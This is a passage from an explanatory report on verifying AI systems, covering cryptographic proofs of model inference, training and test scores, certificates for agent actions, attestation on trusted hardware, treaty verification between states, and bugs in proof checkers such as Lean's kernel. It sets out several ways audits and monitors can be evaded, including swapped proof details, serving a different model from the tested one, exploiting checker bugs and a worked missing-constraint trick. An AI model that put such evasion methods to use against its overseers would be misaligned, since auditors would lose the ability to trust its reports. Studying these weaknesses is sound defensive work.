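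A proof system as a whole can be less secure than its soundness error implies. Liao and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random number happening to let a false proof pass in their system is below 2⁻²²⁰, but they note that security also depends on the commitments and the hash function. Programming mistakes in a proof system can matter more than any of these error probabilities.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

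Gabbay proposes that an AI agent attach a certificate to each important action. The system that receives the request checks the certificate and refuses to act if the check fails. A certificate has six parts:

- policyID, which identifies the rule and the version of the compiler that translated it;
- action, such as "pay 400 to vendor 12";
- pub, the public data needed for the check, such as a commitment to the vendor list;
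- vk, which identifies the approved key for checking proofs;
- paramsHash, which identifies the settings of the proof system;
- π, the proof itself.

The proof establishes that some private data exist for which the translated rule equals 0. If the private data were the vendor list, for example, a bank could confirm that vendor 12 is on it without learning who else is. The bank would not need to trust the agent or know how it works. But if the bank can already see the list and the invoice, it can put the numbers into the formula itself and doesn't need cryptography. A proof is useful only when some of the data are secret or the calculation is long.

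Gabbay says that a certificate does not prove that the policy was wise, that the compiler is free of bugs, or that people managed the proof system's settings properly. The payment rule, for example, is a flawed policy because it does not address paying an invoice twice. If the agent pays vendor 12 twice for the same invoice, both payments give 0 and both get valid certificates.

Reusing a certificate is a related problem. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a small prototype that prevents it. Each proof applies to one agent, one plan, one time and one single-use number. A gateway keeps a list of the numbers it has seen and rejects any proof that reuses one. The rule and the other checks amount to 531 equations. On a desktop computer, making a proof took about 0.35 seconds and checking it took 0.31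 seconds, including the time to start the program. The proof was 805 bytes long.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also separate three kinds of evidence that people often run together:

| Evidence of | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who or what made the request? | The request came from the company's purchasing agent |
| Authorisation | Does this request satisfy the policy? | The policy allows a payment of 400 to vendor 12 |
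| Execution | What happened afterwards? | The bank sent 400 to vendor 12 |

A valid signature from the purchasing agent does not show that the policy allows the payment, and a proof that the policy allows it does not show that the bank sent that amount to that vendor. Circumstances can also change between the check and the payment, for example if the company removes vendor 12 from its list. The proof can't prevent this, because the prover makes it before the action. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest attestation or a trusted record of what ran as remedies, but leave the problem open. The problem is smaller when the bank that checks the proof also makes the payment, and more serious when an agent can act directly on a company's servers, where nobody else carries out the request.

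A proof about an AI model can also be reused in the wrong context. Liao and colleagues study reward models, which score other models' replies and help train those models. They took a general-purpose proof that a reward model had calculated a score and swapped the details attached to it, such as the request, the model commitment and the numerical settings. The proof stayed valid after all six kinds of swap because the statement it proved included none of those details. A provider could therefore have presented an old score as the answer to a new request. Their own system includes the details in what the auditor checks, and it rejected every swap they tried.

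### Proving which model replied

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference, which link a reply to committed weights, could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

Rounding complicates these proofs, as it does the verification of serving software, because the equations require exact numbers. Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve both replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers and behaves slightly differently. In one test, Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original 86.3% of the time. For two other models of about that size, the accuracy of Sable's versions on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version chose a different token from the original 6.8% of the time on one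 set of texts and 9.4% on another.

The provider must therefore serve the whole-number version to customers who want proofs. If it served the original, it sometimes could not prove its honest replies. An auditor should also run any safety tests on the version that customers get.

Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and the random choices between likely words. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only a single token, the model's first choice after a passage of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random choices, and that if someone cuts a reply short, the remainder still passes as a shorter reply. A customer therefore could not rely on FlashProve to detect that a warning had been cut from the end of an answer.

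FlashProve keeps models secret better than Sable does. Its proofs hide the weights, although one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a secret model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable, in its current form, for models whose weights are already public.

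The table compares recent systems with zkLLM, an influential design from 2024. The zkLLM times come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures come from Solberg. The developers used different hardware and proved different statements, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Does it hide the weights? |
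|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | 8 MB | By design, but part of the secrecy argument is unfinished |

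FlashProve-Next (Song, 2026) is slow for such a small model because it attempts the harder task of proving replies from ordinary serving software without replacing the model. The proofs are also meant to cover things that customers cannot see, such as hidden instructions in the prompt and how much reasoning the provider paid for. If this works for large models, providers will be able to serve the original model and still prove its replies.

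Progress has been fast. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Qu and colleagues took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to produce a proof for GPT-2, a far smaller model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a transformer one component at a time, with proofs of less than 4 kilobytes per component, but it measured complete layers only for very small models and estimated the time for GPT-2.

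Cost is still a problem for everyday use. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the reply with the same whole-number model. At public prices for computing power, that comes to 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is a small price for settling a dispute, but a provider that proved every reply would need dozens of times as many chips.

Liao and colleagues had similar results for reward models. For models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, complete proofs took between 50 and 206 seconds to make, and auditors needed 2 to 5 seconds to check them. In the slowest case, linking the calculation to the committed weights took three quarters of the time. The proof begins after the software has turned the text into numbers, so an auditor has to establish separately that the numbers came from the right text.

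### Proving how a developer trained a model

A regulator may care more about how the developer made a model than about which model replied. A proof of training would show that a stated procedure, applied to committed data, produced the committed weights. The developer could then prove, for example, that the data did not include a certain collection of books, without revealing the data itself.

Proofs of training require far more computation than proofs of inference because training repeats a larger calculation many times. In each iteration, the model processes some examples, and the software then works out how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove one iteration for VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014. At that rate, a run of 100,000 iterations would take nearly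 three years to prove. Another system took around 100 hours to prove that training on a standard set of small photographs had protected the privacy of the data. Liang and colleagues consider proving the complete training of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

Researchers have had more success with small models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes ZKAudit, which can prove the training of a compact image classifier and a recommendation system. An auditor can then ask about the secret data and model, such as whether the data included copyrighted works or whether the system censors certain content.

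### Proving a test score

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving the training by proving how well the finished model does on a test. The order of the steps matters:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer fixes the equations for calculating the score and commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights achieve a certain score on those texts.
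5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is acceptable.

If the developer saw the texts before committing, it could train the model on them and get a good score that meant little.

The usual score measures how well the model predicts each next word. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, the score is

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

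A model that gave two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 would score 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, and a perfect prediction would score 0. Auditors can choose other scores, such as one that compares results for two groups of people to look for unfairness, or one that measures how likely the model is to refuse dangerous requests.

The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times are for proofs of the main operations in a transformer on texts of 512 tokens, not for complete proofs. At 131 seconds each, proofs for a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours on one machine. The proving time does not depend on how long the developer trained the model.

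The method has a drawback for auditors who rely on secret tests, because the developer must see the texts to run the model on them and could use them to train its next model. The auditor therefore needs new texts for each audit. The developer also knows the scoring method in advance and can prepare the model for it. The proof rules out a false score, but the auditor still has to choose a test that is hard to prepare for and gives some evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

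### When is a full proof worth the cost?

Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a framework for organising such audits. It helps a company choose a proof system, keeps track of the committed models and data, runs the proof software and stores the results for the auditor. They tested it with two back ends, on small models for tabular data and on a compact image classifier. The framework added a small and stable amount of time, which became negligible as the proofs grew. This suggests that organising the audits is not the main obstacle, but the framework does not reduce the computation that the proofs require.

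One reason for such audits is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more on the road. An AI company could similarly prove a test score for one model and then serve users another, so it must also prove that its everyday replies come from a model with the same cryptographic commitment as the one tested.

Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs make most sense for audits on demand, where a company has to answer for a particular decision and can wait for the proof. For a constant stream of replies, it is cheaper to check a sample. They describe a system called IMMACULATE, in which the provider proves a random selection of replies and uses a chain of hashes to fix the rest, so that it cannot change them later. If a provider cheats on a fraction f of its replies and an auditor checks k of them at random, the chance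 of catching at least one false reply is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If the provider cheats on 1% of replies, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of catching it. This is enough to deter a company from routinely using a cheaper model to save money. But if a provider changes only one important reply in a million, 300 checks have only about a 0.03% chance of catching it.

Other methods need less computation but weaken the guarantee in different ways. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate results and reveals only the neurons along a path through the network. Making the commitment takes a few milliseconds, and checking the proof takes about 12. But the proof is about 3.4 MB, much larger than zkLLM's, and the checker sees some of the weights. Another system, Priveri, splits the calculation among several organisations and mixes in test questions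 at random. It took about 22 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model, but it relies on the organisations not colluding.

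## What can trusted hardware show, and is it enough for agreements between states?

Attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. The server runs the computation once, inside a trusted execution environment, and a chip signs a report of which software was loaded. But anyone who relies on the report must trust the chip and everyone who could have tampered with it. A company and its auditor may accept that, but two rival governments have much more reason to refuse.

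### Attestation step by step

Take an auditor who wants to send secret test questions to a server in a developer's data centre. The auditor needs to know that the server will run the agreed test program and nothing else. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how attestation provides this evidence:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
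2. When the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The layers run from the firmware, which starts the machine, through the operating system to the test program. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The trusted execution environment creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
4. The auditor sends a random number.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the new public key and the auditor's random number.
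6. The auditor uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature, and compares the measurements with those of the software that both sides agreed on.
7. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts the questions so that only the holder of the new private key can read them, and sends them.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The new key prevents the operator from showing a report from one machine and receiving the questions on another. In tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that protects both the main processor and the GPU, the whole exchange took about 1.2 seconds.

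In a common design, the chip combines the measurements into a single running value v, which starts at zero. For each new layer it calculates

new v = H(old v, hash of the next layer).

If any layer changes, the final value changes. Malicious software that loads later cannot restore the right value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen value.

A measurement is a number, so the auditor also has to know which software it belongs to. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which the developers publish the source code and anyone who compiles it in the prescribed way gets an identical file with the same hash. The auditor can compile the code personally or rely on others to do it, since one honest outsider who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

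The measurements describe what the server loaded, which may differ from what it runs later. Trask and colleagues give the example of a server that allows remote logins, where an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed its report. The agreed software must therefore leave out remote logins and other ways to interfere, and somebody must check that it does. Formal verification could prove that the test program never sends the questions anywhere else, and attestation could provide evidence that the server loaded that program.

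### Whom the auditor ends up trusting

The signature is only as good as the people and organisations behind it:

- **The chip's designer**, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia, may have left a flaw or a hidden way in. The designer also guards the keys behind the certificates, and a thief who stole them could certify a fake chip.
- **The factory** may have altered the design. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain that nobody knows how to inspect a finished advanced chip completely without destroying it, because it has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Inspectors who destroy one chip cannot be sure about the next, since there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical.
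- **The firmware's author** usually keeps the lowest layers of code secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. The auditor can at least reject old versions with known faults. Every customer also gets the same firmware, which makes it harder to target one of them.
- **Whoever has physical access** to the server may be able to tamper with it.

In 2025, academic teams with physical access to servers broke the protections of current Intel and AMD chips. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is still not meant to prevent such physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that it does not plan a fix, for the same reason.

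This position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company with guards and a reputation to protect. It is much less reassuring when the owner of the servers is the party under suspicion. Trask and colleagues write that an operator and a manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the protections. That claim is too strong for an operator willing to tamper with its own machines, because the academics defeated the protections without the manufacturers' help.

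### Audits that hide both the model and the questions

Attestation can keep an auditor's questions secret from the developer, which cryptographic proofs of a test score cannot do. The auditor could also keep them secret by testing its own copy of the model, but the developer would then risk losing control of the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret.

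In a trial reported in November 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. Neither side had to reveal its secret material. AVERI used questions from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI tests, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed the questions before. Both sides checked the attestation, sent their material in encrypted form to a protected server with an Nvidia H100, and approved the program before it ran. AVERI's staff then decrypted and judged the replies. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own secret questions. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

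Code is harder to handle than data because each side may also want to hide how its software works, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets and send them out. Under the proposed solution, each side can black out parts of its code if software confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data over a network.

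Google's trial did not meet this standard. Gemini's software uses some of Google's private functions, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much work, so AVERI could not check all the code. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system builds. Google owned the model and ran the data centre, and its own service signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI knew about the private functions and accepted the setup.

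The trial is therefore good evidence that a developer can prevent test questions from accidentally leaking into its training data, but weaker evidence that an auditor could stop a developer determined to steal them. Accidental leaks are a real problem. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also links the audit to the model that customers later use. A protected server hashes the model, the test program and the questions, runs the test, and signs a statement that links these hashes to the score. It publishes the statement in a public log. When a customer later sends a prompt, another protected server checks that the model it has loaded matches the one in the log, and returns the reply with a signed statement of the model's score. This would catch a company that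 passed the test with one model and served another.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's protected servers, which had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without the protection and $0.12 on a GPU. Doing without a GPU thus raised the cost about 22-fold, and the protection slightly more than doubled it again. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

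Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that forging the result would require breaking every type of chip. But every type would also hold the model and the audit questions, so breaking any one of them would be enough to steal both.

### The cost on current chips

Protected GPUs have since greatly reduced how much attestation slows computation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with protection on and off. With well-chosen settings, protection reduced tokens processed per second by only 1–3%. The loss was 10–13% for training on eight GPUs and 30–40% for generating replies with badly configured software. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells this technology.

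The GPUs calculate at their normal speed, and the extra time is spent encrypting data sent between chips. Each command to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test program, a step with about 180 separate commands took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When the software bundled the commands, the same step took 4% longer.

Measurements on the older H100 vary more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found losses of 4–8%, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. Trask and colleagues cite a figure below 5% from Nvidia, not from their own trial. All of these losses are small compared with the overhead of a cryptographic proof.

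| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of evidence about replies | 1–21% fewer tokens per second on well-configured GPUs | 41–50 times the original computation for Sable, 70–95 times for FlashProve |
| Cost of evidence about training | 10–13% lower speed on eight GPUs | Impractical for large language models |
| Can the auditor hide the questions from the developer? | Yes | No, because the developer must run the model on them |
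| Can the developer hide the weights from the auditor? | Yes, if the agreed program does not release them | Yes with FlashProve, but Sable's proofs gradually reveal them |
| What the checker must trust | The chip's designer, the factory, the firmware's author and whoever has physical access | The cryptographic assumptions and the proof software |
| What a cheat could do if that trust is misplaced | Forge reports and read secret data | Prove false statements |

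The difference is greatest for training. A developer could train a model on protected chips and publish signed reports of the program and data it used. But Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and leading developers train on many thousands of chips at once. Encrypting the traffic between servers may add more overhead.

An auditor could also combine the two, relying on attestation for routine replies and saving zero-knowledge proofs for disputes.

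### What could governments verify?

A government that signs a treaty on AI owns or controls its data centres, has engineers who can take a server apart, and may have strong reasons to cheat. Harack and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, examined this harder case in July 2025. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a treaty must cover small sites as well as large ones.
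- Better algorithms may quickly increase what developers can do with the same number of chips.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail, so inspectors need methods that do not expose it.

Their main finding is that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Making this possible for rules on AI in data centres would take a few years of serious effort. They also find that detailed rules for mobile devices, especially weapons, face technical and political obstacles that may prevent agreement. They conclude that research and policy work done now could make later treaties cheaper and safer to verify.

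| Type of agreement | Could governments verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge about AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
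| Regulating weapons that use AI | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The last row is already relevant, because in November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. A country cannot easily let its rival examine the software in its missiles, and without such access the rival cannot tell whether a person has to approve a strike.

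For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose to combine attestation with a neutral site that both governments build and guard together:

1. Chips in one country's data centres produce commitments to the programs, data and models they use.
2. That country sends the same material to the neutral site in encrypted form.
3. Software at the site recalculates the commitments, to confirm that this really is what the chips used.
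4. The software runs the other country's secret tests on the material.
5. Only the result leaves the site.

One version relies on the protections already built into some AI chips, but each government may distrust the other's chips. A second version instead puts special devices in the data centre's network to make cryptographic commitments to all the traffic between chips. These devices can use older, simpler chips, which the two governments could inspect or manufacture together. In both versions, inspectors would check the hardware at installation and monitor it continuously afterwards to make physical tampering harder.

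Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Several months looks optimistic for the network devices, since the same study doesn't settle how difficult and expensive they would be at scale.

According to the team's later summary, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), existing chips already allow verification on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. For the most sensitive work, a system that governments could rely on may take a few years of intense effort. The five years in the table also assume serious effort throughout, so they do not simply run from the study's publication.

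Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are similarly hopeful about the long term but warn that governments could probably get around current technical methods. They recommend several independent layers of evidence: features in the chips, devices on the network, sensors for measurements such as power use, whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and intelligence work. The last three need relatively little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

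### Computers that nobody has declared

Even perfect attestation covers only the computers that produce reports. A country could truthfully attest every calculation in its declared data centres and still train a forbidden model in a building the other side doesn't know about.

The same problem can arise inside a declared data centre. A data centre with 10,000 chips can provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the operator submits valid reports for work that takes 200,000 chip-hours, the other 40,000 are unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle or broken, or they may have done forbidden work. Power meters can help, because busy chips use much more electricity than idle ones. Inspectors would still need a good estimate of how long the declared work should take, since an operator could overstate that time to hide other work.

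The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would avoid some of these calculations through a stricter rule. Operators would have to switch off chips wherever the available methods could not rule out forbidden uses, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what a running chip computes, but everyone would lose the legitimate work the chips could have done.

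To find undeclared data centres, governments first need reliable records of how many chips exist and who has them. Keeping such records is more feasible for AI chips than for most goods because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. A registry could identify each chip by the private key inside it. If governments do not trust the keys, Harack and colleagues mention the simpler option of gluing glitter to the chip and photographing the pattern, which is very hard to copy.

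Inspectors can use records to set an upper limit on how much computing power a country could be hiding. Suppose the records show that a country has received a million AI chips, and inspectors find 950,000 in declared data centres and good evidence that 30,000 others were scrapped. The remaining 20,000 are only 2% of the total, but they could be enough for a serious violation, since Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of chips for several months as large-scale computing. Better algorithms would make the missing chips more useful every year. The true number of missing chips would be larger if the country had secret factories, smuggled chips in or used powerful gaming chips that the registry does not cover.

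Inspectors would have to confirm that each site contains the hardware its owner declared, and that nobody has moved or altered it. They would also need the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. There are already millions of chips, too many to examine each one often. Harack and colleagues suggest a full check when a site joins the scheme, followed by random visits and new checks after repairs. A visit alone reveals almost nothing about what the chips are computing, but it can provide evidence that the devices producing the commitments are genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater physical access can often make up for technical methods that do not exist yet.

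Intelligence agencies would have to look for sites missing from the records. Satellites can spot large buildings, and data on electricity supply can reveal unexplained demand. These clues weaken if developers can spread training over many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume they can. Informants might know about a secret project, but a government may be unable to use their information publicly without exposing them.

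*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The agency combines inspections, cameras, satellite images and records of nuclear material, and it found undeclared nuclear work in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. It can also test the area around a site for traces of nuclear material. Computing leaves no such residue, so inspectors who arrived after a secret training run might find only ordinary servers.

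The United States and China have planned government talks on AI safety since their summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and verification among the issues that could derail the talks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published in November, recommends combining human oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring. It says that these methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

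## What must hold for a valid proof to be believed?

A regulator's software may accept a developer's proof of a false claim about a server if something in the trusted base is wrong. The chance of this is at most the sum of the chances of each separate fault, so the most likely fault matters most. For example, Sable's proofs have a soundness error of about 1 in 10³¹. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that programmers had left out one of the equations, the risk would be about 1%, and a smaller soundness error would not noticeably reduce it.

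The table covers the trusted base layer by layer. It does not cover the separate problem of whether the proved statement is the right one.

| Layer | Kind of proof | What could go wrong | What people can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Both | It accepts an invalid proof | Recheck the proof with separately written checkers |
| Models of the processor and operating system | Formal | The real machine does something the model rules out | Run the same instructions on both and compare |
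| Translation of the program into equations | Cryptographic | An equation is missing, so wrong answers also satisfy the rest | Prove that each input allows only one answer |
| Cryptographic assumptions | Cryptographic, and formal proofs about cryptographic code | Somebody finds a fast attack | Rely on methods that experts have tried to break for years |
| Setup parameters and keys | Cryptographic | Somebody keeps a secret from the setup, or the checker holds the key for a different program | Share the setup among many parties and regenerate the key from the source code |
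| Match with the deployed system | Both | The proof is about other code than the code in use | Compare hashes, or use attestation if the hardware is trustworthy |

### Bugs in proof checkers

In Lean, large programs help to find a proof, but a much smaller program called the kernel checks it, so only the kernel has to be right. A kernel bug is serious because it could let through a contradiction, and a single contradiction is enough to prove anything. Suppose a developer got the kernel to accept that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by n gives 0 = n for every number n. If n is the number of files that a server has leaked, the developer could "prove" that it leaked none.

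Lean's developers fixed two bugs of this kind in one week of July 2026. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have cruder ways to cheat.

The second bug was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. The disproof relied on a gap in the Lean kernel's checks on certain nested data types. The developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported it.

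In September the security company Trail of Bits found another way to get a false result, also while using an AI model. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a few lines of nonsense as a proof of one of the hardest theorems in mathematics. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

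Rocq, which checked the no-crash proofs for 123 libraries, has had similar trouble. Carneiro writes of "periodic news of unsoundnesses" in Rocq, which arose because many features of its kernel interact in complicated ways. Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel partly for this reason, and from the start cited separately written checkers as a further protection.

### Checking a proof from someone you distrust

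A dishonest developer does not need a kernel bug. The file that contains the proof might change the meaning of a word in the theorem, so that nothing counts as a "leak", or add the theorem itself as an axiom. Lean's *Comparator* describes a tool that guards against such tricks. A regulator could use it like this:

1. The regulator writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof.
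2. The developer sends back a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator processes the files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code in the files can change.
4. It confirms that the theorem and every definition behind it are the same in both files.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms that the regulator allows.
6. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the regulator wants, through a separate checker called nanoda.

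To trust the result, the regulator must control the challenge file and everything it imports, and must not have opened the developer's file on the same machine beforehand, because code in that file could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must also work, and at least one of the kernels must be correct.

Jason Rute, writing in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), doubted that these assumptions are realistic, since they presume that an independent party wrote the challenge. This matters for AI governance because if a developer writes both the theorem and the proof, step 4 only compares the developer's text with itself. A regulator who wants the protection needs staff or contractors who can write the theorem, or at least read every definition in it.

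Comparator could not stop the trick behind the Collatz disproof because the fault was in the kernel. Nanoda did not have that bug, but Lean (2026) warned that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different one in nanoda. Kumar demonstrated this with a nanoda bug that its developers had only just fixed.

A second checker is therefore much better protection against accidents than against attack. If each of two unrelated checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a particular faulty proof, the chance that both will accept it is 1 in a million. But an attacker who knows one bug in each checker can get past both every time. Each additional checker still forces the attacker to find another bug and exploit it in the same file.

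The Kernel Arena, Lean's public comparison of proof checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026, some of them variants of one another. Lean's official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 of the arena's invalid proofs, while nine other entries accepted at least one. A perfect score is evidence only about the kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of. Two months before the July fixes, the official kernel would presumably have passed whatever tests existed then.

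The Arena's results also suggest that rechecking takes little time. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest entry took about one minute. So when somebody finds a bug in a checker, a regulator who has kept the developer's proof can run it through the repaired version, which is easier than re-examining most other kinds of safety evidence.

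### What seL4's proofs assume

The seL4 team publishes a list of everything its proofs take for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes:

- about 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written by hand for one type of processor), mostly for entering and leaving the kernel;
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel;
- hardware that works as the model predicts and that nobody has tampered with;
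- correct handling of caches, the small fast memories inside a processor;
- devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory.

For a few processor types, users no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code. Some of the solvers this tool uses give less assurance than Isabelle, which checks the rest of the proof.

The last item on the list would need particular care in an AI data centre. Graphics chips and fast network cards read and write memory directly, so a faulty driver for either could overwrite the kernel without violating any theorem. The seL4 team says such drivers must be verified too.

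One of seL4's theorems is that secrets do not leak from one program to another. The theorem covers only the leakage routes included in the model, and the team acknowledges that real hardware has others, such as how long an operation takes.

The list of assumptions is long, but it lets reviewers concentrate on a couple of thousand lines of code and some specific questions about the hardware, rather than the whole kernel. The team thinks a fault in these assumptions is much more likely than an error in the checked proof.

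A model can also leave out a detail that looks too minor to matter. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes such an omission in CompCert. Certain PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a number, enough for −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert's model of the processor did not include this limit. The compiler therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432 without violating its proof. The next program in the chain rejected the number as out of range. If it had cut the number down to 16 bits instead, the compiled program would have used the wrong amount of memory.

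### Missing equations, secret numbers and keys

In a cryptographic proof, the translation from program to equations can leave out a detail too. Suppose an auditor wants to check one of seven replies, numbered 0 to 6. To choose fairly, the two sides generate a random number, 23, divide it by 7 and take the remainder. Since 23 = 3 × 7 + 2, the auditor should check reply 2. The translated program contains the equation

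23 = 7q + r,

and another rule that r is between 0 and 6.

This would be enough for ordinary whole numbers, but proof systems calculate with remainders, and modulo 31 the equation has a solution for every r. A provider that wants to hide reply 2 can choose r = 4 and q = 16. Then 7 × 16 + 4 = 116, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 31, so the equation holds. The provider gets a valid proof that the auditor should check reply 4. To prevent this, the programmer must also require that q is no more than 3.

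Mistakes like this are common. In a 2024 survey of known vulnerabilities in succinct-proof software, Chaliasos and colleagues found that missing constraints were the most frequent fault in the equations. Ordinary tests tend to miss them, because an honest provider would enter q = 3 and get the right answer.

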